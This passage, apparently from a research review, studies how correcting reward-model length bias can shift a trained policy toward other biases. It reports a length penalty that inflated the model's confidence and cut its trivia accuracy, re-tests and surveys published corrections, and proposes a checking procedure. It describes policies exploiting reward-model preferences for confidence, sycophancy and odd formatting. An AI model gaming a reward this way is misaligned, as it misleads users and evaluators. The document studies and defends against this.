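| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Compared with training without a penalty, the larger penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also raised the model's stated confidence and lowered its accuracy on trivia by 15 percentage points. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage. How often the model abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them did not clearly change.

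Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution. They argue that hedges use up tokens and reward models score hedged answers lower, so a policy under a length penalty gains reward in two ways by dropping them. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the drop in accuracy. The team did not directly test whether the trained policies earned more of their reward through confidence, so the two changes could be separate effects of the penalty. It is clearer that the penalty did harm than that the harm was bias substitution, but the size of the harm is uncertain, with a 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty of 0.29 to 0.52.

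The size of the penalty also matters, and the team chose it by hand instead of estimating the reward model's length bias. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, and the smaller penalty removed that increase. With the smaller penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were within or close to the margin of error. The larger penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The experiment therefore shows that a strong length penalty can seriously harm other qualities of the answers, but not that a moderate one usually does.

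### Published corrections under the same test

The team also re-tested post-hoc calibration and the probe on everyday instructions. As in the earlier comparison, five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers. Three of the researchers had helped develop the probe. The table shows how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choice to the uncorrected model's, after a statistical adjustment for length. A figure of 50% means the correction made no difference.

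| Reward model | Calibration | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |

Calibration made the chosen answers worse for two models, even though it reduced the pooled correlation between reward and length. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, it turned a mild preference for longer answers to the same prompt (a correlation of 0.07) into a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.14). The probe helped four models and harmed one. Most of these effects are small, and the adjustment for length is imperfect, so a correction could have changed some of the figures just by changing the length of the chosen answers. Because the team did not track other features here, it could not tell whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution.

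Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias and found none that reported the evidence needed to certify success.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Target reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Target reward rose, but other features were not fully tracked | 12 |
| No separate measurement of the correction's effect on target reward | 13 |

The five include the two re-tested corrections and R-DPO, which lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% in one summarization setting. Park and colleagues called this drop statistically insignificant, but the survey describes it as significant. A fourth method balances the training data so that length no longer predicts the raters' choices. When Bu and colleagues trained a policy this way, its answers shrank from 198 to 125 tokens. A GPT-4o judge comparing them with an uncorrected policy's answers preferred the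 corrected policy's 25% of the time and the uncorrected policy's 45% of the time.

Most of the other works are uncertified but not known to have failed. The twelve with rising target reward include ODIN, whose policies did well against others with responses of similar length. Two later groups reimplemented ODIN and found no advantage over an uncorrected policy, but one did not match response lengths and the other may have implemented it badly. None of the 30 works measured how confident the trained policy sounded, which shifted in the team's own experiment.

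A newer paper, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to providing the required evidence. Its method edits the final layer of a reward model so that it depends less on several features, with the edits chosen separately for each dataset. On a test built from Arena votes in which style conflicts with preference, the method raised one reward model's accuracy from 20% to 56%. Liu, Miao and colleagues then used that reward model to select answers from two language models and to train both. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results less verbose and less sycophantic, with comparable quality.

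This follows the recommendation to check more than one policy and more than one feature. However, the judge's three ratings don't cover confidence, even though the method is also meant to reduce bias towards it. If quality is the target reward, comparable quality means that the correction did not raise the target reward. Liu and colleagues can call the result a success only if reducing padding and flattery is worthwhile in itself. That view is reasonable, but they need to state it as part of the target.

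### A checking procedure

These results suggest the following procedure, which builds on the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues.

1. **Write down the target and the features to track.** Do this before training, along with the smallest change in each that would matter. Choose a measure of the target that does not depend on the reward model, such as an answer key or trusted labels for the new answers.
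2. **Record the spread of the scores.** Compare the standard deviation on the same answers before and after the correction. If it changes much, rescale the corrected scores or adjust β, so that both policies train equally hard.
3. **Train in pairs.** From the same reference policy, train one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and repeat both with several random seeds. Use at least two reference policies from different model families.
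4. **Measure new answers.** Have all the policies answer prompts that were not in the training data, and compare target reward and every tracked feature within each pair.
5. **Vary the strength.** If the target reward does not rise, try a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction.
6. **Estimate the correction again from other data.** If the first estimate came from AI judges, use human votes, and see whether the outcome changes.

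The last step matters because the estimated bias can depend heavily on the answers in the fixed set. In one simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, changing only the average length of those answers moved the estimated length coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4 and changed the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

As a first check that takes less compute than full training, a developer can sample many answers from the reference policy and select the one each reward scores highest. This shows how the reward behaves under optimisation, but it cannot reveal answers that only training would produce. Full training is practical for small models, and the team ran its own experiments on single GPUs.

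The team recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, because they are linked. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although this association does not prove that it would.

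A developer who wants a longer list can start with the 12 biases that *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for in AI judges. Nine concern the answer itself and can be tracked in a policy's output: length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone, concrete detail, and cues to gender or race. The other three concern the order of the answers or the surrounding text. Because the benchmark is a fixed set, it can show which features sway a reward model but not which ones a policy will exploit. The developer also has to decide which features belong on the list, since concrete detail, for example, often improves an answer.

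The results then lead to different decisions:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Target reward rises, tracked features stay within their limits | Keep the correction |
| Target reward rises, another bias grows | Keep it only if the gain outweighs the new bias; otherwise correct both and check again |
| Target reward stays the same, nothing else changes | Leave the correction out |
| Target reward stays the same, another bias grows | Stop |
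| Target reward falls at full strength but rises at a lower one | Use the lower strength, after checking the other features |
| Target reward falls or fails to rise at every strength | Stop |

If weaker versions also fail, the correction is probably removing something useful along with the bias, and changing its strength will not help. Correcting several features at once does not remove the need for these checks, because the policy can still exploit a feature that was not corrected.

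### What the check cannot certify

A clean result means only that the developer found no substitution among the tracked features. Some features that reward models favour are hard to anticipate. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit, which found that the Skywork reward model from their training experiment favoured triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. Automated searches for such preferences can add to the list of tracked features, but cannot show that it is complete.

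Averages can also hide a change in a feature the developer tracks. If a policy became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence might stay the same while its answers became more misleading. Comparing results by difficulty and topic would catch this case.

The choice of target measure can matter even more. MMLU and TriviaQA both have answer keys, but in the training experiment, accuracy on MMLU stayed between 0.61 and 0.62 under every penalty. A developer who had used MMLU to represent the target reward would have missed the large drop on TriviaQA.

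Many uses of a language model, such as writing essays or giving career advice, have no answer key, so the developer has to rely on human or AI judges. These judges may share the bias being corrected or prefer a new bias that replaces it. For example, judges who like confident answers could rate an overconfident policy as an improvement, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the correction worked. Trusted labels avoid this only if they are free of both biases, and labels collected for the original answers do not cover the new answers that the trained policy writes.
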